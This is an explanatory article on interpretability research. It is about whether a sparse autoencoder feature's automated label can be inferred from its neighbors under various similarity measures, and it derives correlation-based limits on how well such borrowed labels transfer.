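# Inferring a Feature's Meaning from Its Neighbors in Activation Similarity Space

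## What the inference is and what it works on

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks work. Much of it consists of writing a short description, or label, for each of a network's internal parts. A large network has too many parts for people to study by hand, so a common shortcut is to find the labeled parts most similar to an unlabeled one and assume that it has roughly the same meaning.

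A feature is a part of a language model that researchers extract with a second, smaller network. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) lists the three nearest neighbors of feature 4248 in the model Gemma-2-2B, along with their labels. One neighbor relates to approval, one to improvement and optimization, and one to the idea of "best" or "optimal". Someone who saw only those labels would guess that feature 4248 concerns praise or high quality. That guess is close to the feature's own label, "phrases that signify quality, reliability, or suitability".

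The same list contains feature 608, labeled "references to individuals named Robert". Its neighbors concern smoking and health, the name Robert, and the word "once". A researcher who copied the first neighbor's label would wrongly conclude that the feature is about smoking and health. Feature 13603 has a label about conditional and uncertain language, but its neighbors concern medical procedures, invitations to take part, and disappointment. A researcher could not reasonably guess the feature's label from those three neighbors.

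### Neurons and learned features

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. A neuron is one hidden unit inside a layer. At each token, it combines the layer's inputs into a single number, its activation. When the activation is well away from zero, researchers say the neuron fires.

Researchers can label a neuron by looking for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common, but often these texts share no evident theme. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. In the small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, one neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination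 of neurons. These combinations interfere little with each other because most concepts are absent from most texts. On this view, it makes more sense to label the combinations, though Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) have since argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons do have one main function.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for those combinations. It receives a list of the model's activations, written as a vector h, and has to rebuild h as a sum of a few items from a large stock. The items are the features, and the full stock is the dictionary. Two equations describe the device. The encoder computes how strongly feature i fires:

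zᵢ = σ(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The decoder then adds up the contributions of all m features:

ĥ = d₀ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

In the encoder, eᵢ is the feature's direction, and the product eᵢ · h is large when h points that way. Adding bᵢ shifts the result up or down. The function σ then sets weak results to zero, so most features are inactive on most tokens. The simplest version zeroes only negative results, while others zero everything below a higher threshold or keep only the few largest results. In the decoder, each active feature adds its decoder direction dᵢ, scaled by zᵢ, to a constant d₀. Training adjusts all these weights to make the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping the total activation small. In the form Lin and colleagues give, it minimizes ‖ĥ − h‖² + α(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|). A larger α makes activations sparser but the reconstruction less accurate.

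Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a separately weighted decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the decoder's output. The neighbors of features 4248 and 608 come from comparing only decoder directions.

Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and some of the features respond mostly to one kind of text. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which one feature fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. The neuron whose activity correlates best with that feature fires on a mixture of non-English languages.

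### How a unit gets its label

The word "unit" covers both neurons and features, since researchers label them in much the same way. People wrote the early labels by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had GPT-4 read passages where a neuron fires and write a short explanation. OpenAI published the results for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in three hundred, scored 0.8 or higher, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly.

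Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open version of the procedure for SAE features, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run about ten million tokens of text through the model and record where each feature fires. A language model, the explainer, then reads 40 firing passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked, and writes a description. The explanation score measures how well a second language model can use that description to predict where the feature fires in other passages.

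Researchers compute the score in several ways. In simulation, which goes back to Bills and colleagues, the scoring model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. In detection, the model predicts only whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. Fuzzing is a token-level variant in which the model predicts whether the feature fires on the marked tokens. A label that names the right words but omits the contexts in which they activate the feature can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test. When they compared the scores with human ratings, fuzzing agreed best (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

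Anyone reusing a label should know which activating passages the explainer read. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from a feature's strongest activations are specific but miss much of its weaker firing, while labels written from the whole range of activation strengths can be too broad.

The test result also depends on which passages are chosen as examples where the feature is silent. If they are random text, a label that gets only the general subject right will still separate most of the feature's passages from them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter protocol. The explainer and the scorer use separate sets of articles, and the test includes up to 50 passages per feature on which the feature is silent but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. A label borrowed from that neighbor would wrongly predict that the feature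 fires on these passages.

### The inference, step by step

With these parts in place, the inference runs as follows.

1. Unit A has no label. Among the labeled units, B is the most similar to A under some chosen measure.
2. B's label describes B well.
3. Units that are similar under this measure usually have similar meanings.
4. Therefore B's label, or something close to it, probably describes A.

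Finding B takes only arithmetic, but B may not be close to the original unit, because every unit has a nearest neighbor, even one with nothing close to it. The explanation score is used to judge B's label. The inference also depends on the claim that similar units have similar meanings, which is an empirical claim and a different one for each measure of similarity.

Bricken and colleagues offer some support for the inference. When they plotted the decoder directions from three dictionaries in two dimensions, the features for Arabic script fell into one cluster and those for base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits) into another. They suggest this happens because features with related meanings tend to call for similar predictions, and so push the neurons in similar directions. But the inference depends on the converse, that features with similar directions have related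 meanings, and two directions might be close for some other reason. The smoking feature beside "Robert" may be an example of this, or it may be far from "Robert" and only closer than the other features.

For each feature, Lin and colleagues list its decoder neighbors and the three features whose labels are most similar to its own. The five features on quality, Robert, order in time, relative clauses and conditional language have fifteen decoder neighbors in total, and only one of these, the other Robert feature, is also a neighbor by label. This is a rough check, because with thousands of features to choose from, two reasonable lists of three can easily have nothing in common. The small overlap therefore doesn't show that either list is wrong, but it does mean that closeness in direction and closeness in description are far from interchangeable.

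Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, automated the inference as a baseline for models they had trained to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,550 held-out features, the baseline finds the most similar feature in the training set and copies its label. Under simulation, where 100 is perfect, the copied labels scored 33.7. That is a little over three quarters of the score for the features' own labels, which was itself only 43.3.

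In the same experiment, a language model judge rated how closely each proposed label matched the feature's existing label, and copied labels scored 58.5 out of 100. Another method, which inserts the feature into the untrained model and asks the model to define it, scored only 40.1 with the judge. But it beat the copied labels 36.4 to 33.7 under simulation, which tests how well a label predicts firing. This method had an advantage, since Li and colleagues kept the best of five attempts. Even so, the results are what one would expect if neighbors often share a subject but differ in detail.

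### Three things "meaning" can refer to

That pattern is easier to understand if we split a unit's "meaning" into its trigger (the inputs that make it fire), its effect (what its firing does to the model's output) and its topic (the broad subject a person would file it under).

Units can share a topic but fire on different inputs, as base64 features show. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, one feature fires on all base64 text. In a larger dictionary, three features cover the same ground, which they call feature splitting. One prefers letters, one prefers digits, and the third fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary readable text. Copying the label "base64" from one to another would get the topic right but wouldn't help predict which of them fires on a given token. The three features also have similar effects, except that the digit feature promotes further digits much less,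 because the model's tokenizer would have merged two neighboring digits into a single token.

What activates a unit can also differ from the unit's effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition and promotes the idea of war. The feature makes sense only when its inputs and effect are considered together, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name John in two unrelated settings, a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and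 one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated label, written from the inputs on which it fires, does not mention John.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well labels describe a feature's effect on a model's output. They amplified a feature while the model wrote a text, then asked a judge model to use only the feature's label to tell that text from two others written with random features amplified. For one set of Gemma-2 features, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with labels made from passages where the feature fires, and 56.5% of the time with labels made from the tokens the feature promotes. Guessing would give 33%. On tests of what makes a feature fire, the labels made from firing passages did better.

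The most common form of the inference therefore has a mismatch, because decoder directions bear most directly on a feature's effects, while the usual automated label describes its trigger. A researcher who copies B's label to its decoder neighbor A is using a similarity in what the two features contribute to infer when A fires. Similarity in firing would be better evidence about the trigger but would leave the effect open. For feature 4248, the neighbors were enough to establish the topic, but not whether the feature fires on "best", on "reliable" or on both.

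### Where researchers meet it

Most people come across neighbors on a feature dashboard, a web page that gathers what is known about one unit. Neuronpedia, the largest public collection, lets visitors search more than 50 million units by label or by running a text through a model. Bricken and colleagues also published a map for browsing their features, with similar features close together.

A typical Neuronpedia page describes a GPT-2 feature labeled "terms related to the act of cleaning". It lists tokens the feature promotes, including "cleaner", "linen" and, less obviously, "ashore". One panel is for the features most similar by cosine, and another ranks neurons by how strongly their activity correlates with the feature's. Even the top-ranked neuron may correlate only weakly. Here its correlation is 0.11, so its label is almost no evidence about whether the feature relates to cleaning.

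*Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* cautions that a unit's strongest examples can mislead, and the site's dashboards let visitors test a feature on their own text. This test is worth doing before applying a feature's label to a neighbor, because the feature may have more than one label. For example, a Gemma-2-27B feature on Neuronpedia has two automated labels from different explainer models: "associated with or correlated with", and one about "close", "closely" and related words. Under the second label, the feature should fire on a sentence about a shop close to the station, but under the first it should not. A researcher would have to choose between these labels before applying one to a neighbor.

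## Ways of measuring similarity between two units

On Neuronpedia's page for the cleaning feature, the cosines come from the SAE's weights alone, while the correlations come from running text through the model and recording which units fire. The two measures can rank quite different units first, so a claim about a unit's "nearest neighbor" is incomplete without the measure used.

### Comparing weights

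For two features i and j, the decoder cosine is

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

The cosine similarity between two features' decoder directions is 1 when the directions point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It needs only the weights, so researchers can compute it for every pair of features in a large dictionary. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, note that it measures whether two features write in similar directions but not whether they are active on the same tokens.

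Two directions with a high cosine can still differ considerably. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.74, the part of one perpendicular to the other has length √(1 − 0.74²) ≈ 0.67. Later layers of the model can respond to that part too.

The measure also assumes that a given direction means the same thing for both features. This is reasonable within one dictionary but less safe between layers. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 and worried that the model's internal organization might shift from layer to layer. Their early results with decoder cosine were unpromising, and they turned to measures based on how features fire.

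Encoder cosine is the same formula with eᵢ and eⱼ in place of dᵢ and dⱼ. It reflects when features fire better than decoder cosine does, but it omits the threshold. Suppose two features have identical encoder directions, but one fires when e · h exceeds 1 and the other only when it exceeds 3. Their encoder cosine is 1, but the second feature does not fire on many of the inputs that activate the first.

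Encoder cosine also ignores which activations actually occur. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the model's activations, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together. Before any threshold, the correlation between the two encoders' outputs is

(eᵢᵀ Σ eⱼ) / √((eᵢᵀ Σ eᵢ)(eⱼᵀ Σ eⱼ))

This measure equals the encoder cosine if activations vary equally in every direction, but *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2024) found that activations in Gemma-2-2B vary more in some directions than in others. Two encoder directions at right angles can therefore give correlated outputs.

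In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k strongest features on each token, whether a feature fires also depends on how strongly the others activate. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how such an SAE can learn the right decoder direction for a concept while the paired encoder almost never activates strongly enough to reach the top k. A comparison of decoder directions would still count this feature as a good match for the concept.

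Decoder cosine and encoder cosine often agree. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched features from a public Gemma dictionary to features in its own dictionary, once by each measure. Most features with a close match by one measure also had a close match by the other, but a smaller group matched different features depending on which weights were used. Researchers can make the same two comparisons for neurons, using a neuron's input weights as its encoder direction and its output weights as its decoder direction.

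### Comparing firing

The other common approach is to run text through the model and compare the two units' activations token by token. If the units have activations aₜ and bₜ at token t, with averages ā and b̄, their Pearson correlation is

r = Σₜ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σₜ(aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ(bₜ − b̄)²)

Pearson correlation takes the strength of firing into account, which makes it sensitive to a few tokens with very large activations. It also barely distinguishes units that never fire together from unrelated units. If two features each fire on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength, and never together, their correlation is about −0.01, compared with the 0 expected of unrelated features. A feature for Monday and one for Tuesday could therefore appear unrelated by this measure.

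Some researchers don't subtract the averages, which gives something close to a cosine between the two activation records. Balcells and colleagues advise against calling this "cosine similarity" because the name is misleading, as the measure is unrelated to the angle between two decoder directions.

Several other measures use only whether each unit fires, not how strongly. Suppose feature A responds to animals and feature B to dogs. Over N = 1,000,000 tokens, A fires on n(A) = 10,000, B fires on n(B) = 2,000, and both fire on n(AB) = 1,900. These counts give the following values.

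| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P(A given B) | n(AB) / n(B) | 0.95 |
| P(B given A) | n(AB) / n(A) | 0.19 |
| Jaccard overlap | n(AB) / (n(A) + n(B) − n(AB)) | 0.19 |
| Phi coefficient | (N·n(AB) − n(A)·n(B)) / √(n(A)·(N − n(A))·n(B)·(N − n(B))) | 0.42 |
| Pointwise mutual information | log₂(N·n(AB) / (n(A)·n(B))) | 6.6 bits |
| Simple matching | share of tokens on which both fire or both are silent | 0.99 |

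A and B look almost identical by the measure in the first row and distant by the measures in the next two. Most of the gap comes from their different firing rates. Even if A fired on every token where B fires, their Jaccard overlap would be only 0.20 and their phi coefficient (Pearson correlation applied to yes-or-no firing) only 0.45. The actual values are close to these ceilings. Someone who ranked A's neighbors by Jaccard could easily pass over B in favor of a feature that fires about as often as A but has less to do with animals.

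The two conditional probabilities are more useful for labeling because they have a direction. If A fires on animals and B fires on dogs, the label "animals" would be true of B but too broad, and "dogs" would be wrong for most of the tokens on which A fires. Balcells and colleagues call the two directions necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is how often the earlier-layer feature fires when the later-layer one does, and sufficiency is how often the later-layer feature fires when the earlier-layer one does. For example, they found a feature for mentions of Estonia that almost never fires unless a feature for Baltic places has fired in the layer before.

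P(A given B) can also be high simply because A fires often. If A fires on nearly every token, the probability will be close to 1 whatever B is. Some dictionaries contain many such features. In the most extreme dictionary that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined, about 10% of the features fire more than 90% of the time.

Pointwise mutual information corrects for this by comparing the overlap with chance. If A and B fired independently, they would share about 20 tokens. They share 95 times as many, so their score is log₂ 95, or 6.6 bits. The measure is unreliable for rare units. Two features that each fire on ten tokens, with only one in common, score 13.3 bits, twice as much as A and B.

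Simple matching is of little use for sparse features because nearly all the agreement comes from tokens on which neither feature is active. If A and B never activated on the same token, their simple matching score would still be 0.988.

### Removing indirect links

Two units sometimes fire together just because each tends to fire with a third. Suppose feature C fires on 1% of tokens, and features D and E each fire on half of those tokens, independently of each other. On all other tokens, D and E each fire 0.1% of the time, again independently. The phi coefficient of D and E is 0.41, almost the same as that of A and B, although D and E are linked only through C.

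The Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, can separate these cases. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, apply it to SAE features. They set sᵢ to +1 on a token where feature i fires and to −1 where it doesn't, and fit a probability to every combination of firing and silent features:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ gᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of features and the second over single features. Each gᵢ absorbs how often feature i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is then what remains between i and j once the model has accounted for their firing rates and for all the other features. In the example, the coupling between D and E is exactly zero. For A and B, if they were the only two features, it would be a quarter of the natural logarithm of their odds ratio, or about 1.9:

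J = ¼ ln[(1,900 × 989,900) / (8,100 × 100)]

A strongly negative coupling indicates that two features fire together less often than their firing rates would predict. Bhalla and colleagues expect this between features that cover different ranges of a graded concept like temperature. A search for related features therefore has to include strongly negative couplings as well as strongly positive ones. Their comparison of five measures on graded concepts favored Ising couplings and conditional co-activation over decoder cosine.

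The method can remove an indirect link only if the feature responsible is in the dictionary. If no feature corresponded to C, the coupling between D and E would stay positive. The method also ignores how strongly features fire, and it has many couplings to fit. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, most of which seldom or never fire together, so there is little data for estimating many of the couplings.

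### Comparing effects on the output

Two units can also be similar in what they do to the model's output. To measure this, a researcher adds each unit's decoder direction to the model's activations, or removes its contribution, and records the changes in the model's scores for possible next tokens. If Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the two lists of changes, a natural measure of similarity is their cosine:

(Δᵢ · Δⱼ) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δⱼ‖)

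Zhang and Wang compared two features in the model Pythia-160M, one that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74, but their encoder cosine is only 0.21. In a sample of Wikipedia text, the first feature fired 316 times and the second 57 times. They fired on only seven of the same tokens, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.02.

The researchers then added each decoder direction, at equal strength, to the model's activations at the end of 18 short prompts, such as "The committee's primary", on which neither feature was already firing. Both additions made "aim" more likely as the next word, raising its score by an average of 0.56 and 0.61. The changes across the 18 prompts were also closely aligned, with a cosine of 0.94. The two features therefore have very similar effects, even though their firing is barely related.

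That result covers a single word, which Zhang and Wang chose after an exploratory search, so the features might differ in their effects on other words. Any measurement of effects depends on the prompts, the size of the change and the outputs the researcher looks at. Adding a direction by hand also bypasses the encoder, so the experiment can't show when either feature would normally have its effect. Measuring whether features fire together can't replace such an experiment, because Balcells and colleagues found only a weak relationship between Pearson correlation and the effect of ablating one feature on another.

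### Writing in similar directions without firing together

There is evidence that the case of "the" and "whose" is typical of nearest neighbors in at least some dictionaries. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 features on one layer of the small model Pythia-70M, changing only the random starting weights between runs. For each feature that reappeared in the other runs, they used decoder cosine to find its closest match in another run and its nearest neighbor in its own dictionary. They then measured how the feature's activations correlated with those of each.

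A feature's match in another run fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. For a feature's nearest neighbor in the same dictionary, the median correlation was at most 0.03, no higher than the limit Lim and colleagues report for random features with similar firing rates. Predicting a typical feature's firing from its nearest neighbor's would therefore be hardly better than chance.

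The way SAEs work gives some reason to expect this. Two features that write in nearly the same direction are wasteful if they fire on the same token, since one of them could do the job alone. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes a design in which this is explicit. The SAE picks features one at a time, and after each pick it subtracts what that feature explains. Suppose it has just picked feature i, and that both decoder directions have length 1. The match between feature j and what is left of the activation h is

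h · dⱼ − (h · dᵢ)(dᵢ · dⱼ)

If dⱼ is the same as dᵢ, this is zero, and feature j adds nothing. The dictionary can therefore contain features with closely aligned directions, as long as they don't fire on the same input. Ordinary SAEs choose all their features in one step, so they lack this safeguard, but the pressure to keep activations sparse also discourages closely aligned features from firing together.

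But the pressure doesn't eliminate overlap. Zhang and Wang took pairs of features with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 from several families of SAEs and checked which tokens they fired on. In an average SAE, 30% of the pairs were near-duplicates, meaning that each feature fired on at least 80% of the other's tokens. In another 15%, one feature's tokens fell largely within the other's. Only 22% fired on mostly separate tokens, and the remaining third partly overlapped. Among pairs with a cosine below 0.3 and similar firing rates, 80% fired on mostly separate tokens.

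These results seem to contradict those of Lim and colleagues because the two teams selected their pairs differently. Lim and colleagues took each feature's nearest neighbor, however far away it was, and their dictionaries contained almost no near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang required a cosine of at least 0.7. Being a feature's nearest neighbor is therefore much weaker evidence of shared firing than having a high cosine with it, and even among pairs with a high cosine, about one in five overlap little.

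Decoder cosine has a clearer relationship with labels. Zhang and Wang converted each feature's automated label into a vector, with similar meanings giving vectors that are close together. Across 95,206 feature pairs from 136 SAEs, label similarity tended to rise with decoder cosine. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.42, and it was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs. This is a moderate correlation. Its square implies that the ranking by cosine accounts for about 18% of the variation in the ranking by label similarity.

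Nearest neighbors can have related labels and still not fire together if, like the base64 features, they share a topic but respond to different tokens. In one of the dictionaries Zhang and Wang studied, a feature for "they" and a feature for "he" and "she" have a decoder cosine of 0.76. Any reasonable labels for them would mention third-person pronouns and so count as similar. But the features respond to different pronouns, and in a fresh sample of text they never fired on the same token.

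If this explanation is right, such features should fire together more often when the window is wider than one token, since a passage that contains "they" often also contains "he" or "she". Li, Michaud and colleagues counted two Gemma-2-2B features as firing together if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Counted this way, pairs with higher decoder cosine similarity did have higher phi coefficients, though the pattern was weaker in the model's first layer than in a middle one.

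It is less clear how many pairs are like the pronouns. Zhang and Wang gave GPT-5.6 Sol example passages for pairs of features that had a high decoder cosine but fired on mostly separate tokens, and asked it twice how the features in each pair were related. It identified 16% of the pairs both times as distinct types within one category. For 51%, it found too little evidence to judge in at least one of the two runs. In a smaller matched comparison, 13% of the high-cosine pairs were siblings of this kind, compared with 3% of low-cosine pairs. Shared topics are therefore part of the explanation, but they may not account for all of it.

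### Choosing between encoder and decoder

Zhang and Wang argue that researchers should look for redundant features by comparing decoders rather than encoders. One reason they give is that a model's activations cluster around an average direction. An encoder that pointed that way would fire on almost everything, so training pushes encoders to be nearly at right angles to it. In their view, an encoder's direction therefore reflects the need for sparsity more than it reflects meaning.

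The other reason is that training discourages duplicate encoders but does not directly penalize duplicate decoders, so redundancy can persist in the decoders. If two features had the same encoder and threshold, they would fire on the same inputs at the same strength. A single feature with decoder direction dᵢ + dⱼ could then replace them, giving the same reconstruction with fewer active features.

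The first argument is weak because, in their own measurements, encoder directions typically lie at 88 to 93 degrees to the average activation and decoder directions at 90 to 94 degrees. Both are close to right angles, so this can't be a reason to trust one and not the other. The second argument is a good reason to look for redundancy among decoders. But it relies on features with the same encoder and threshold firing on the same inputs, which is what a researcher needs to know before copying a label that describes when a feature fires.

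Encoder cosine is therefore the more relevant of the two for a label of that kind, and a record of actual firing is even better because it includes the effects of thresholds and competition. The two cosines can differ widely. Among pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, Zhang and Wang found an average encoder similarity of only 0.43 for the quarter of features that contribute most to total activation, compared with 0.66 for the rest.

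### How the data change the neighbors

Measures of firing also depend on the text. If a researcher measures A and B on a forum for dog owners, where dogs are the only animals anyone mentions, A might fire on 1,900 tokens, all of them shared with B, and B on 2,000. Their Jaccard overlap would then be 0.95 instead of 0.19. The units are the same, but this text doesn't mention the cats and horses that would distinguish them.

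The choice of dataset can distort measurements of similarity, especially for polysemantic units. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles. In a collection of philosophy texts, it would look the same as a feature for Socrates alone. In a small random sample of general text, it might not fire at all, which would make most measures of firing undefined or meaningless.

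The amount of text matters for the same reason. For features in two adjacent layers of GPT-2, Balcells and colleagues found that at least 96% of pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens. With 10 million tokens, this fell to 86%. They chose 10 million after finding that a tenfold increase changed the correlations by an average of only 0.0002. Most of the correlations are close to zero with any amount of text, so this average gives little information about whether the few highest values, which determine a feature's neighbors, would stay in the same order.

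Researchers also have to decide what counts as firing. Bhalla and colleagues count any activation above zero. Li, Michaud and colleagues require a value above 1. Balcells and colleagues require at least 20% of the feature's own maximum, because maximum values vary widely between features. A drawback is that a single extreme activation can raise the feature's threshold on every other token. Researchers studying neurons have to choose a threshold, because neuron activations are rarely exactly zero.

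The activation threshold can change whether two units look similar. Suppose a researcher raises the threshold for A so that only A's 2,500 strongest tokens count, while B still fires on 2,000. If A responds most strongly to dogs, all 1,900 shared tokens may still count, which would raise the Jaccard overlap from 0.19 to 0.73. If A responds most strongly to wild animals and only weakly to dogs, all the shared tokens may drop out, which would reduce the overlap to zero.

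Looking only at a unit's strongest examples amounts to setting a very high threshold, so it has the problem of thresholds as well as the dependence on text. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons of the language model BERT in four datasets. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often shared a clear pattern, but the pattern could be quite different in another dataset. Two units might therefore seem to have the same meaning in one dataset and unrelated meanings in another.

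How similar two units look also depends on which unit's strongest examples the researcher reads. If A and B overlap to the same degree at every activation strength, A will fire on about 95 of B's top 100 tokens and look like a copy of B, but B will fire on only about 19 of A's top 100.

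## How much of a label a given similarity guarantees

Suppose a researcher has chosen a text, a threshold and a measure, and finds that an unlabeled unit A is similar to a labeled unit B. How well B's label fits A depends on both that similarity and how well the label fits B. For correlation and Jaccard overlap, these two numbers are enough to calculate the lowest score the label could get on A.

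### A lower limit from angles

Let s be the label's simulation score on B, which is the correlation between B's real activations and those predicted from B's label. Let a, b and p be the vectors of A's activations, B's activations and the predictions over the same tokens, each with its mean subtracted and then scaled to length 1. The correlation between any two of these lists is then the dot product of their vectors, which is also the cosine of the angle between them. So if A and B correlate at r, we have a · b = r, b · p = s, and the label's score on A is a · p.

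Both a and p have a part along b and a part perpendicular to it:

a = r b + √(1 − r²) u

p = s b + √(1 − s²) v

Here u is the pattern in A's firing that B's firing does not account for, and v is the pattern in the predictions that B's firing does not account for. Both have length 1 and are perpendicular to b, so the label's score on A is

a · p = rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) (u · v)

The last factor can be anything from −1 to 1. The score is therefore at least

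rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

The same result follows from angles. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 25.8 degrees. If a and p are both 25.8 degrees from b, they are at most 51.7 degrees from each other, so their correlation is at least the cosine of 51.7 degrees, which is 0.62.

| r (A with B) | s (label on B) | Lowest possible score on A | Score if u and v are unrelated | Highest possible score |
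|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derived this limit to let search programs rule out distant items without comparing each one. He also derived a limit from straight-line distances instead of angles, but it is weaker (0.20 instead of 0.28 in the second row). *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves that no better limit exists for correlations in general by showing that for any r and s there are three variables that reach it exactly.

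The lowest possible score is above zero only if r² + s² is greater than 1. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* gives the same condition for knowing the sign of a third correlation from the other two. The condition is hard to meet with real labels. At s = 0.8, which only about one in 300 of OpenAI's GPT-2 neuron labels reached, r has to be above 0.6. At s = 0.43, the average Li, Guo and colleagues found for features' own labels, r has to be above 0.90.

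At the boundary, where r² + s² = 1, a label written for B may not describe A at all. Suppose B fires on "he" and "she", which are equally common in the text, and A fires only on "he". The explainer saw only passages with "she", so its label for B mentions only that word. A correlates with B at r = about 0.71, and the label's predictions correlate with B at s = about 0.71, so r² + s² = 1. But the label is wrong about every token on which A fires.

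For units that fire rarely and are either on or off, the lowest possible score is a little higher. Say B fires on 100 tokens, A fires on 64 of them, and the label predicts a different 64 of the same 100. Then r and s are both about 0.8. The two sets of 64 must share at least 28 tokens, so the score is at least 28/64, or 0.44, instead of the 0.28 in the table. In general, the lowest score for such units is (r² + s² − 1)/(rs), so the condition for a positive guarantee is the same.

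The limit applies only if the score s is a correlation, which rules out detection and fuzzing scores. It also requires r and s to be measured on the same tokens, but in practice s usually comes from passages selected because B fires often in them, and r from general text. Decoder cosine can't be used in place of r, because the nearest decoder neighbors that Lim and colleagues measured typically had an r of 0.03 or less. With r that low, even a label that scored 0.99 on the neighbor would come with no guarantee.

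The limit can also expose bad labels. Balcells and colleagues found two GPT-2 features in adjacent layers with a correlation of 0.99. One was labeled as being about padding or cushioning, the other about objects with flat surfaces. If both labels had scored 0.9, their predictions would have to correlate at 0.5 or more, which is implausible for those two descriptions. Balcells and colleagues read the top examples and found that the first feature fires on the words "pad" and "pads".

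### The likely score

The worst case requires the label to go wrong in exactly the way that A differs from B. If the two leftover patterns u and v are uncorrelated, their product is zero and the label scores rs on A. *When is correlation transitive* proves that rs is also the average score over all possible directions of the three vectors, given r and s. By this estimate, each transfer lowers the label's score but leaves it above zero, even when r and s are too low to guarantee a positive score.

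Correlations in real data can differ from the average. *Correlation and causation explained*, in the statistics magazine Significance, retells an example by Langford, Schwertman and Owens about New York Yankees players in the 2000 season. Triples correlated with base hits at 0.526, and base hits with home runs at 0.293. The product is 0.15, but triples and home runs correlated at −0.096. Leaving out one player with unusually many home runs changed this correlation to 0.067. A few tokens with extreme activations could change the sign of a correlation between two units in the same way.

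A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that it is better to ask what causes the correlations, and its author agreed that the product is useful only when nothing else is known. We usually do know something else about a label. For example, a label written from B's strongest activations tends to be too specific, so it leaves out some of the cases where B fires. A may fire on just those cases, as in the example of "he" and "she", and the label's score on A would then be below rs.

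A label that is too broad can score higher than rs. Suppose B fires only on "he", A fires only on "she", and B's label is "third-person singular pronouns for people". The units never fire together, so r and rs are both about zero, but the label scores 0.71 on each unit. This may partly explain why copied labels can score respectably even when the neighbors they come from fire on different tokens. Such a score is not evidence that A and B are alike in detail, because the label is too broad to distinguish them.

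Neurons can also have strong negative correlations. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) shows that the triangle inequality still holds when opposite vectors count as close, by reversing the sign of a vector. If neurons A and B correlate at −0.9, B's label therefore gives the same guarantee as at 0.9, but for the inputs where A's activation is lowest.

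### The limit for Jaccard overlap

Jaccard overlap, which ignores how strongly units fire, has a simpler limit. If A and B have overlap j, and the tokens on which B's label predicts firing have overlap q with B's real firing, then the label's overlap with A is at least

j + q − 1

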